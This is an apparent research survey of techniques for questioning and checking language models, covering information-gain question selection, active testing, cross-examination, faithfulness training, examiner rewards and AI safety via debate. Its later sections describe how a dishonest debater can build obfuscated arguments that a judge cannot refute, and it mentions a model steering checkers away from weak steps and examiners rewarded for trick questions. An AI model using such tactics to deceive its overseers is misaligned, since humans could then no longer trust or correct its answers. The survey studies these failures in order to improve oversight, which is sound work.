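Choudhury and colleagues built a system that plays 20 Questions by maximising expected information gain. At each turn, a language model lists people or things that the secret could be, and the system removes any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining possibility. From these estimates, the system calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

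They tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask a good question. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, success on animals rose from 45% to 93%. Choosing the question that split the possibilities most evenly gave 83%. Prompting GPT-4o to pick the most informative of the same candidate questions gave 70%. So the model could write good questions but was worse than the formula at choosing between them.

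A model can also learn to choose such questions without running the calculation each time. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, wrote a program that tracks the remaining possibilities and asks the question with the highest information gain. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to imitate it. In one task, where the model has to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 of 24 possible test results, the share of puzzles it solved completely rose from 0% to 93%. Training on this kind of program consistently worked better than training on one that asked random questions. The skill didn't transfer to a new kind of puzzle, though, so an examiner trained this way might need new training for each subject.

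They also point out that when the hidden fact fully determines the answer, maximising information gain means splitting the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible. Bisection is an example. If a single fall is equally likely on any of 1,024 days, finding the day takes ten bits of information, and each question about the midpoint provides one.

Information gain has also helped to choose scientific experiments. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) combines two models, one trained to estimate how likely a hypothesis is and another that predicts experimental results. On a set of biology problems, the experiments chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as those chosen by the best prompted model. The advantage varied, and on one dataset the leading methods tied.

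In *Forty Questions* (2026), the unknown fact is which of 94 language models is answering. Each question asks for one word, such as the name of a mammal or a bird. The best single question identified the model at most 15% of the time, but 14 well-chosen questions identified it 90% of the time. The researchers could measure in advance what each question would reveal because they had answers from known models, but an examiner looking for an unknown error has no comparable data.

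### When random choice does as well

Active selection often fails to beat random choice in language model training. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained each model on pairs of its own replies, with a judge marking the better reply in each pair. Active selection chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the reply pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's probabilities. Judges preferred the resulting models' replies little or no more often than with random choice, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own replies are so varied and relevant that a random sample of them is hard to improve on.

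They did find one benefit when training the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random selection sometimes ruined the model's general abilities, and active selection prevented this. The models they tested had at most about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

*Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) examines why active learning does poorly with only 100 to 500 examples. The usual methods look for examples that are informative or different from one another, but neither quality correlated with how well the trained model translated. The order of the examples mattered more. *ALPET* (2025), which trains models to detect Wikipedia sentences that need a citation, reports that active selection often brought only marginal gains and that random choice was especially competitive when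 the pool was small.

These experiments measured how well a model learned from the chosen examples. Someone searching for errors can benefit from active selection whenever the errors are predictable, even if the chosen questions would make poor training data. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with prompts that caused no failures in a few attempts, predicts which are riskiest, and uses the remaining attempts on those. This uncovered more hidden failures with the same number of attempts on AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests. If errors follow no pattern, no selection rule can beat random choice.

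### Tests on consistency questions

UK AISI suggested that ideas from active learning might help in the search for related questions, but nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers still usually give every model a fixed batch of questions, whatever its earlier answers, as Paleka and colleagues did.

The experiment by Hyun and colleagues comes close to this approach. They started with 240 rules for altering a text without changing the correct answer, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, to find groups of rules that exposed many failures while using few tokens. On two models and two tasks, every version of the algorithm they tried did significantly better than random search. However, the experiment as a whole generated 18 million groups of rules, so such a search makes sense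 only if testers can reuse the resulting group many times. The algorithm also chose general rules, while an examiner with a single doubtful answer needs specific questions about it.

In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) adapted their questions to a model's earlier failures. One of their tests used the conditional-probability rule. When GPT-4o was the forecaster, questions written by DeepSeek-R1 produced an average inconsistency score of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for questions by the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. This shows that the choice of model writing the questions matters, but not how much of the benefit came from adapting them. That model also wrote new questions instead of choosing from a pool.

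### Where the pool and the predictions come from

Active learning, like internal coherence maximization, depends on someone else to supply the questions. *GuessingGame* (2025) notes that methods based on information gain usually assume a fixed list of possible answers, an assumption that fails in open-ended settings. In Choudhury and colleagues' system, the language model writes both the possible answers and the candidate questions.

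The examiner also needs good predictions of where the errors are. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models are often overconfident about a few possibilities and often suggest ones that earlier answers have ruled out. Without the step that removes the ruled-out possibilities, GPT-4o's success on animals fell from 93% to 25%. Similarly, an examiner with the same blind spot as the model under test would underestimate the relevant question's chance of exposing an error and never ask it.

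Information gain also assumes that θ stays the same. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail when a language model holds the secret in 20 Questions. For example, a model might start with a dog in mind, confirm that the secret is a mammal and a common pet, and finally reveal a cat. The answers are true of both animals, so they don't reveal the switch. An examiner who treats all the answers as evidence about one belief could draw the wrong conclusion.

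### Error bounds when the questions adapt

Choosing questions by their chance of exposing an error biases the estimate of how often a model is wrong. Suppose a pool has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. An examiner asks 50 of each and finds one error among the easy questions and ten among the hard ones. The raw error rate is 11%, but weighting each group by its share of the pool gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% for the whole pool.

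Active testing uses corrections of this kind to estimate an error rate from fewer labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a small model can be used to choose which of a larger model's answers to label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that an earlier correction did no better than random sampling when answers were longer than one token. The paper's method, which groups questions by estimated difficulty, did better.

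Adaptive questioning creates a more serious problem for someone deciding whether to accept an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser checking a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, one of which might be that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If it breaks any of them, checking one at random has at least a 1% chance of revealing the conflict. By the sampling formula, about 300 such checks would miss it less than 5% of the time. But if the organiser bases each question on the model's earlier answers, those answers could steer every question away from the conflict. All 300 checks would then pass, and the 5% figure would no longer apply.

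The paper's solution is to keep some of the questions random. In each round, the organiser draws a random requirement with probability λ, fixed before the round begins, and otherwise asks any follow-up that seems promising. Let ρ be the chance that a random check reveals a false claim, and c the chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly. Even if the follow-ups never reveal anything, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

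q = 1 − cλρ.

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. If the claim is false, it passes each check with probability at most q, whatever the model has said so far, so the score never increases on average. Because it starts at 1, a false claim's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An organiser who accepts only at 20 will therefore accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, for any way of choosing the follow-ups.

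The guarantee can require far more work than checking all 100 requirements once. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly and every question is random, the score reaches 20 after 332 passed checks. If only one question in five is random, it takes 1,663 passed checks, because the bound doesn't count anything the follow-ups might reveal. A true claim is also unlikely to pass that many checks if the organiser's mistakes can make a check fail.

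A verifier needs far fewer rounds when each check has a good chance of revealing an error. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A method published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977 multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so a verifier who correctly runs the test five times, with a new random list each time, will miss it at most about 3% of the time.

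Both examples depend on knowing ρ. In the schedule example, ρ comes from a complete list of requirements, and in the matrix example it comes from algebra. An examiner checking a drug trial can also mix random questions with follow-ups, but cannot calculate how much confidence the passed checks justify, because nobody has a complete list of the questions that could expose a mistake.

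## Searching for and writing questions that expose a contradiction

Active learning selects from an existing list of questions. An examiner without such a list has to make new ones, for example by altering an input repeatedly until the model's answers conflict, or by having a language model write the questions.

### Searching for inputs that break a rule

Fluri and colleagues tried the first method on Leela Chess Zero. They used positions with no pawns and no possibility of castling. Turning such a board through 180 degrees makes no difference to the game, so the program should give both versions the same evaluation. Instead of drawing positions at random, they bred them with a genetic algorithm:

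1. Generate 1,000 random positions with eight pieces each.
2. Score each position by the gap between the program's evaluations of its two versions.
3. Select positions with large gaps, pair them up and exchange some pieces. For example, the two knights on one board might swap with the two bishops on another.
4. Change each position slightly, for instance by moving one piece to a neighbouring square.
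5. Go back to step 2. After 20 generations, start again with new random positions, and stop after 50,000 positions in total.

They ran the algorithm three times, with the program set to 1,600 search nodes. (More nodes mean that it looks at more continuations before evaluating a position.)

| Gap between the two evaluations | Random search | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
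| Over 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found several times as many serious errors as the random search. Small gaps became rarer, which is odd because a search for large gaps should also find small ones. The two searches may have used different tests. In their main experiment, Fluri and colleagues took the largest gap over seven rotations and reflections of each random position, while the genetic algorithm used only the half-turn. If the random search in the table also used all seven, it had more chances to find a small gap in each position.

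It is also hard to tell from the counts how many separate weaknesses the algorithm found. Each new position resembles its parents, so a hundred large gaps could come from a few weaknesses.

Guided search becomes more valuable as a model improves, because contradictions become harder to find at random. Another of their rules is that the evaluation should barely change after the program plays the move it recommends. With a single search node, the evaluations before and after the move differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, so about 25 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding such a case. With 3,200 nodes, the rate fell to 0.03%, and the same chance would require about 10,000 checks.

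A genetic algorithm needs partial successes to build on. For example, a position with a gap of 0.2 can have offspring with a gap of 0.4. If a model's answers either contradict each other completely or not at all, every unsuccessful attempt scores zero, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them.

The chess search used only the program's evaluations, but someone who can see inside a model can also use its internals to choose what to change. Fluri and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained to predict whether a legal case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They used 500 cases, each written as a list of facts. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the verdict changed only in some cases where the model had been close to undecided. They then reworded the fact to which the model's final attention layer gave the most weight. This flipped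 half of the "no violation" verdicts but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts, which suggests that unfamiliar wording pushes this model towards finding a violation, whatever the fact says.

Researchers had searched for contradictions in language models' answers before this. In 2018, Pasquale Minervini and Sebastian Riedel generated sentence pairs on which a model broke simple logical rules, such as the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. They required the sentences to be fluent to keep the search from producing nonsense. In a 2020 paper, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues wrote statements that contradicted a model's explanation, had a second model propose inputs that might lead to those statements, and checked whether the first model then contradicted itself.

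All of these searches start from a rule that someone has written. They find inputs that break the rule, but they can't find a new kind of relation between questions.

### Cross-examination by a second model

A language model can write follow-up questions without any rule. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model cross-examine another about a factual claim. In their example, the claim is that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The procedure has three stages:

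1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, such as whether Roman emperors commonly wore beards. The other model answers them one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. Here it asked whether any records or paintings show Augustus with a beard, and the model answered that none are known.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

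They tested this on four sets of factual questions, using 1,000 from each. The table shows the results when the early 2023 version of ChatGPT played both roles. The comparison method is to ask the model whether it is sure of its claim.

| Question set | False claims caught by "are you sure?" | By one examination | By a majority of three examinations | Share of the majority's rejections that were right |
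|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 70.7% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 71.6% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 77.1% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

ChatGPT answered about 77% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. At the rates in the table, examining each of 1,000 such claims three times would catch about 184 of the 228 false ones and wrongly reject about 34 of the 772 true ones.

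It is less clear how much the questions contributed. The examiner only gives a verdict and never has to point to two conflicting answers. Since it is the same model as the one being examined, its verdict may rely on information about Augustus that it already had. Cohen and colleagues say that more analysis is needed to establish whether the examiner uses the examination in its decision.

The evidence that follow-up questions help is also weaker than the reported scores suggest. Without follow-ups, the reported F1 score for GPT-3 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0% to 68.3%. (F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right.) But the 78.0% comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5%. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, the follow-ups made almost no difference on this set.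 With ChatGPT, the corresponding differences were between one and four points.

Real mistakes were harder to catch than invented ones. When Cohen and colleagues told ChatGPT to make up false answers, a single examination rejected between 84% and 98% of them. Some of the invented answers were absurd, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. A model that invents a false answer on request probably still has knowledge that conflicts with it, but it may have none when it makes a real mistake.

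They read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one other false answer. In one such case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. When the examiner asked again, the model repeated this and added that three edges meet at each vertex, which is true of a cube but not an octahedron.

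Asking about both edges and faces could have exposed this mistake. Asking about edges alone would reveal nothing, because eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges (every edge has two ends), and an octahedron does have 12. But in any solid of this kind, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. If the model also knew that an octahedron has eight faces, its answers would give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4 instead of 2. An examiner has to know that formula, or something like it, to see why the number of faces matters.

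### Questions built from an explanation

The system in *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question. It attaches an expected answer to every follow-up question, so a contradiction is easy to identify.

For example, one question describes a charity dinner at which a Jewish guest donated items for auction and a Sikh guest handed out flyers. It then asks who was giving. The model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and chose the Sikh guest.

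The system breaks the question and the explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Sikh guest, was, giving information). It then looks for four patterns in order of priority and has a language model turn the matching triples into a yes-or-no question.

| Pattern | What it uses | Follow-up question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | A triple from the question that leads to one from the explanation | If the Jewish guest was donating items, were they giving items? | Yes |
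| Branch | Two triples about one person, one from each text | Is handing out flyers the same as giving information? | Yes |
| Explanation statement | One triple from the explanation | Is donating items giving? | No |
| Question statement | One triple from the question | Was the Sikh guest with the flyers giving? | Yes |

Finally, the system puts the questions to the model and compares its answers with the expected ones.

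The third row shows how a false alarm can arise. A model that answers yes to the first question should also answer yes to the third, but the system expects "no" and would record a contradiction. "No" fits the model's final choice, while "yes" fits its explanation. The real inconsistency is between the explanation and the choice, a kind of conflict that Villa and colleagues say their system cannot detect.

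People rated the questions. To earn full marks, a question had to be able to reveal a contradiction and have the correct expected answer. The best version of the system earned full marks on 45.0% of its attempts and produced no question on 30.0%. The best language model working alone earned full marks on 38.3% and produced none on 6.7%. The system's main advantage was that it wrote fewer bad questions. Of the questions it wrote, 64% earned full marks, compared with 41% for the language model.

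The sample is small. All the explanations came from one model's answers to 20 questions, so the 45.0% is 18 questions out of 40. Villa and colleagues also chose the best of many versions using the same 20 explanations, which inflates that version's score. Averaged over all versions, about 31% of attempts earned full marks with the patterns and 20% without. They didn't report how many contradictions the questions exposed.

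Asking for more than two questions per explanation did not produce more good ones. On average, versions that tried to write one question per explanation earned full marks 37.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for two questions and 21.7% for three. This works out at 0.38, 0.65 and 0.65 good questions per explanation. Longer explanations led to better questions, probably because they contained more statements to ask about.

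The system can write questions only about what is in the explanation. In the drug trial, it could write a question about the effect size only if the model's explanation had included it.

### Testing whether a model follows its stated reasoning

A model's reasoning should also help predict its answers to other questions. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income as the reason. It should then be more likely to approve the same application with a higher income. Researchers call the altered version a counterfactual question.

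Hase and Potts (2026) turned this test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They made counterfactual questions in two ways. One was to add a cue to the original question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and use the same question without the cue as the counterfactual. The other was to have a language model write a closely related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture.

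The model being trained answers both questions. A separate model, the simulator, reads only the reasoning and answer for the original question and predicts the answer to the counterfactual one. If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

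Hase and Potts kept questions written by a language model only when the simulator and the model under training disagreed about the correct answer. Otherwise the simulator could have predicted well by answering the question itself, without learning anything from the reasoning.

The method worked well with cues. In one experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the simulator initially detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, and it wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in less than 3% of the other cases.

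More honest reasoning didn't necessarily mean a better answer. In one case, a user asked whether it had been morally unacceptable to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model also answered no. Its reasoning noted her opinion but presented the answer as a moral judgement and didn't mention that her opinion had influenced it. After training, the model reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, said it would go along with her view, and still answered no.

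The improvement was much smaller for the questions written by a language model, at about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Training also did little for cues against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. On a combined measure of detection and false alarms, the score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. As with rule-based checks, the benefit of training with cues didn't carry over to the other kind of question.

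How the questions are made also affects the test's result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared counterfactual questions written freely by language models with questions made by controlled edits. One edit replaces a quantifier, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?". Another swaps a key word for a related one. They measured how much a model's explanation helped a judge predict the model's answer to the new question.

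On average, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. Word swaps often produced the largest gain for the weaker judge, while quantifier changes produced some of the largest gains for the stronger one. The gain varied more between models when the questions were freely written. An examiner who used only one kind of question could therefore misjudge how well a model's reasoning predicts its behaviour.

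### How much ground the questions cover

An examiner that writes its own questions may keep asking about the same things. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) measured this for models that write questions about documents to produce training data, by recording which passages were needed to answer each question.

The questions covered most of the text quickly, and later ones mainly returned to the same passages. In a collection of patient records, up to a quarter of the text was still unused after about 65,000 questions and other requests. Even within one type of prompt, the models tended to use a passage many times or not at all.

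Changing the prompt helped less than one might expect. Alimaskina and colleagues compared five types of prompt, including requests for factual questions, summaries and creative tasks. For each pair, they divided the amount of text that both prompts covered by the amount that at least one covered. This ratio averaged between 0.39 and 0.46 on the longer collections and between 0.55 and 0.68 on a single research paper. They interpret this as evidence that different prompts tend to lead to the same passages, but two prompts that each covered a random 60% of a document would score about 0.43 by chance. The passages still unused after so many attempts are stronger evidence of a bias.

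The models tended to choose passages that stood out visually, such as those with headings, tables, dense numbers or stray formatting code. When Alimaskina and colleagues placed a banner above an inconspicuous paragraph, saying it was the most important passage, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. A model whose answers are being checked could, in principle, use the same effect to draw attention away from a weak step in its argument.

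Their best remedy was to assign each question to a particular sentence. They tested it on documents containing a conspicuous block of leftover web-page code. On the patient records, 52.6% of questions were originally about the code. Asking for four different questions at a time reduced this to 32.1%, and assigning sentences reduced it to 17.4%. But questions about single sentences can miss relations between distant parts of a document, where contradictions often occur. An examiner might do better to assign pairs of sentences, although the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sentences.

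Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, report a similar limit on what extra questions can add. They check a translation or summary by having a language model write questions about one text and answer them from the other. For one set of weak Japanese translations, they ran the procedure ten times at each of several numbers of questions. With three questions per document, one of their scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs. With either ten or twenty questions, it was about 4 points. If each question were an independent sample of the text, going from ten to twenty should have cut it to under 3. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but we would expect this result if the later questions mostly repeat the earlier ones.

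Machine-written questions can still find many errors. Experts had marked 852 errors that changed the meaning in a set of Japanese translations, and 78% of them matched a question whose answer differed between the two texts. In a set of news summaries, the questions found 92% of errors about how people or things were related, but only 34% of errors about what a pronoun or similar expression referred to. A language model decided whether a question matched an error, so these rates may be somewhat too high.

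### Badly formed questions

Raha and colleagues also tested whether the questions a model writes have the answers it assigns to them. They had a model write questions about news articles and label the correct answer to each as "yes", "no" or "don't know". They then gave the model each question again, with the same article.

When they asked only for questions with the answer "yes", 99.4% of the 6,141 questions kept that answer on the second reading. When they allowed all three answers, the model wrote 1,021 questions that it labelled unanswerable, and only 22.3% of these still seemed unanswerable on the second reading. Of the rest, 357 became "yes" and 436 became "no". The model had usually written a vague question about something in the article instead of one that the article didn't cover.

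Raha and colleagues concluded that reliable questions should all have the answer "yes". That works for comparing two documents, but it would be a poor rule for testing a model, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass.

False alarms make up a larger share of reported violations as models improve. Suppose an examiner writes 1,000 questions, of which 10 would expose a real error. Another 50 are badly formed, and half of those produce an apparent contradiction. The examiner reports 35 violations, and 25 of them (71%) are false alarms. If the same examiner questions a better model with only two errors to expose, it reports 27 violations, and 25 of them (93%) are false alarms.

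Filtering helps but can remove a large share of the questions. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), a small language model wrote 8,200 multiple-choice questions for an environmental science course. Format checks left 6,043. Requiring the model to be at least 90% confident of the answer left 3,426, and checking that each question fitted its topic left 3,205, or 39% of the original set. The confidence check, which removed the most questions, probably discarded some clear but difficult ones along with the ambiguous ones.

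The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more targeted filter. A model answers each question several times, and a judge compares the intended answer with any common alternative. If both answers fit, the question is underspecified, as with "Who was US president in 1963?", where both John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson are correct. If neither answer fits, the question contradicts itself. The filter discards both kinds of question.

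It also discards questions for which the judge prefers the common alternative to the intended answer. This removes many errors in the answer key. But if the judge shares a widespread misconception with the model being tested, the filter will discard exactly the questions that could expose that misconception.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes an automated consistency test of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If a model fails to produce a usable concept or multiple-choice question for a case, the test excludes that case from the model's score. This prevents formatting failures from counting as contradictions, but it also means that two models' scores may be based on somewhat different questions.

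### Rewarding an examiner for its questions

Reinforcement learning could improve an examiner by rewarding it for every contradiction it finds. But ambiguous wording also produces apparent contradictions, and writing an ambiguous question is easier than finding a real error, so this reward would encourage trick questions.

The same problem arose in *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), which trains models in a related skill, writing maths questions of a chosen difficulty. The model being trained, the asker, puts several trial questions to two other models, the solvers. It reads summaries of their answers and then writes a final question. The asker succeeds if exactly one solver gets that question right.

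Because nobody supplies the correct answer, the benchmark version has a third model answer the final question three times. If its three answers agree, they count as correct; otherwise, the asker fails. The third model has to be about as good as the solvers, but it can be weaker than the asker.

Suppose an asker wrote a question whose answer was in effect a coin toss. The third model's three answers would agree a quarter of the time, and exactly one solver would then match them half the time, so the asker would succeed one time in eight. If the third model answered only once, the asker would succeed half the time. That is more often than the best of the five models Pratt and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded 44.9% of the time by writing real questions.

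Questions that a model answers inconsistently, as if by coin toss, weren't a common problem in the benchmark. The third model disagreed with itself in fewer than 1% of sessions, no doubt partly because maths questions usually have one answer. Questions about medicine or politics would leave more room for ambiguity. Weaker askers mostly failed because their questions were too easy.

When Pratt and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B as an asker, they used a single answer, which came from the asker itself. The reward was 1 if exactly one solver was right, 0.2 if both were, and −0.2 if neither was, so a garbled question received the same penalty as an excellent one that neither solver got right. They found that it helped to score questions that were too easy higher than questions that were too hard, possibly because unclear questions tend to be grouped with the ones that are too hard.

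The success rate rose in all three training runs. The trained model also became slightly better at answering maths questions, although nobody had rewarded it for correct answers. For example, its average accuracy on a 2025 competition paper rose from 54.2% to 57.2%. Its accuracy on an older set of papers fell by less than a percentage point.

ASK-E measures difficulty, so it doesn't show that the same training would produce an examiner that finds contradictions. Its third model suggests one safeguard. An examiner could put the same questions to several other models and get no reward if they all appear to contradict themselves, since the questions are then probably flawed. But the examiner would then also get no reward for finding errors that all the models make.

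Another safeguard is to penalise false alarms. Suppose an examiner earns 1 for a real violation and loses c for a false alarm, and let p be its estimate of the chance that a particular violation is real. Reporting the violation is worthwhile only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the examiner should report a violation if it is more likely real than not. With c = 9, it should report one only if it is at least 90% sure. A high penalty keeps the questions fair but also discourages the examiner from reporting subtle contradictions, which are hard to be sure about.

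Someone still has to decide which violations are real. Fluri and colleagues expect that as errors become rarer, examiners may have to accept less reliable checks and have people or trustworthy models review the results. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, a filter that removed 80% of the badly formed questions and 10% of the good ones would leave 14 cases for a person to review, of which nine would be real violations and five false alarms. This is manageable if the reviewer can recognise a badly formed question, which is easier than judging the original answer but still requires some knowledge of the subject.

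## Letting an opponent choose the question

Rewarding an examiner for every contradiction it reports encourages trick questions. In debate, the examiner is an opponent that wins only if a judge agrees that it has exposed a mistake, and the other side can reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI models. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Because only one model can win, each has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case.

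In their example, a user asks where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first model objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Nobody had to list passports as a question in advance. The models also skip most of what could be said about either place, because a model that changes the subject instead of answering an objection loses.

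### One path through a million claims

Suppose a defender supports its claim with four subclaims that must all be true, supports each of those with four more, and continues for ten levels. The bottom level has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 claims, each simple enough for the judge to check. The opponent picks one of the top four subclaims to contest, the defender supports that one with four more, and the opponent picks again. After ten choices, the judge checks the one claim that remains and decides the whole debate on it.

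If the top claim is false and each group of four implies the claim above it, the opponent can always find a false subclaim to contest. Whether one path is enough depends on how well the opponent picks. The table assumes that exactly one claim at the bottom is false.

| Chance of picking the false subclaim at each level | Chance of reaching the false claim at the bottom | Debates for a 95% chance of reaching it |
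|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | About 3,070 |
| 25% (random choice) | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 3.1 million |

A good opponent can also locate an error when no two answers conflict yet, which bisection alone cannot do. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the defender claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It must also give a figure for each half of the range, such as 97 below 512 and 76 above. The judge checks only that 97 and 76 add up to 173. The opponent knows that the upper half contains 75 primes, so it contests the figure of 76, and the defender has to split the upper half. After ten halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

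### What a judge can decide in theory

A judge with limited computing power can check some answers that it could never have found, such as the solution to a large sudoku. Debate extends this by letting an opponent reply. The defender then needs a statement that stands up to every possible reply, and each further round adds another layer:

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … the judge accepts (x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

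Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in the class PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that decides it correctly if both sides play optimally. The number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

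The judge may need to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a defender that writes out every step of a computation and an opponent that points to one step as wrong. For a circuit with 1,048,576 logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate the opponent means, then three more for the gate's two inputs and its output. They prove that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

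Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the false branch, as in the top row of the table. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their experiment, debaters competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

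### Obfuscated arguments

When people played the game, dishonest debaters could often construct arguments whose flaw nobody could locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 account of these experiments, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises under the following conditions:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. Only a few steps in the argument are wrong, so a judge who checks one step will almost always find it correct.
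3. The argument is too large to search at random.
4. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are. The honest opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Some honest arguments look the same to the judge. They are also long, a few errors would ruin them, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be an error somewhere. The honest defender can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found such an error if it existed.

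Under the first four conditions, the opponent knows a false branch exists but picks a branch no better than chance, as in the bottom row of the table. The fifth condition rules out a simple remedy, because a judge who accepted every argument in which nobody could find a flaw would reward obfuscation, and one who rejected all such arguments would lose many correct ones.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A fast test shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent probably can't always tell which. If it could, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and factoring numbers this large is believed to be infeasible. The prime-counting debate also halves a range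 of numbers, but there the opponent could work out the right count for each half.

They don't expect this particular trick to succeed, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. Their general recipe is more worrying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these statements is false, but the opponent can do little better than guess which. After ten rounds, the opponent has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of having picked a false statement every time.

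As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments about the same questions were long too. Some had around 30 claims even though less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a bottom-level claim to side with the honest debater.

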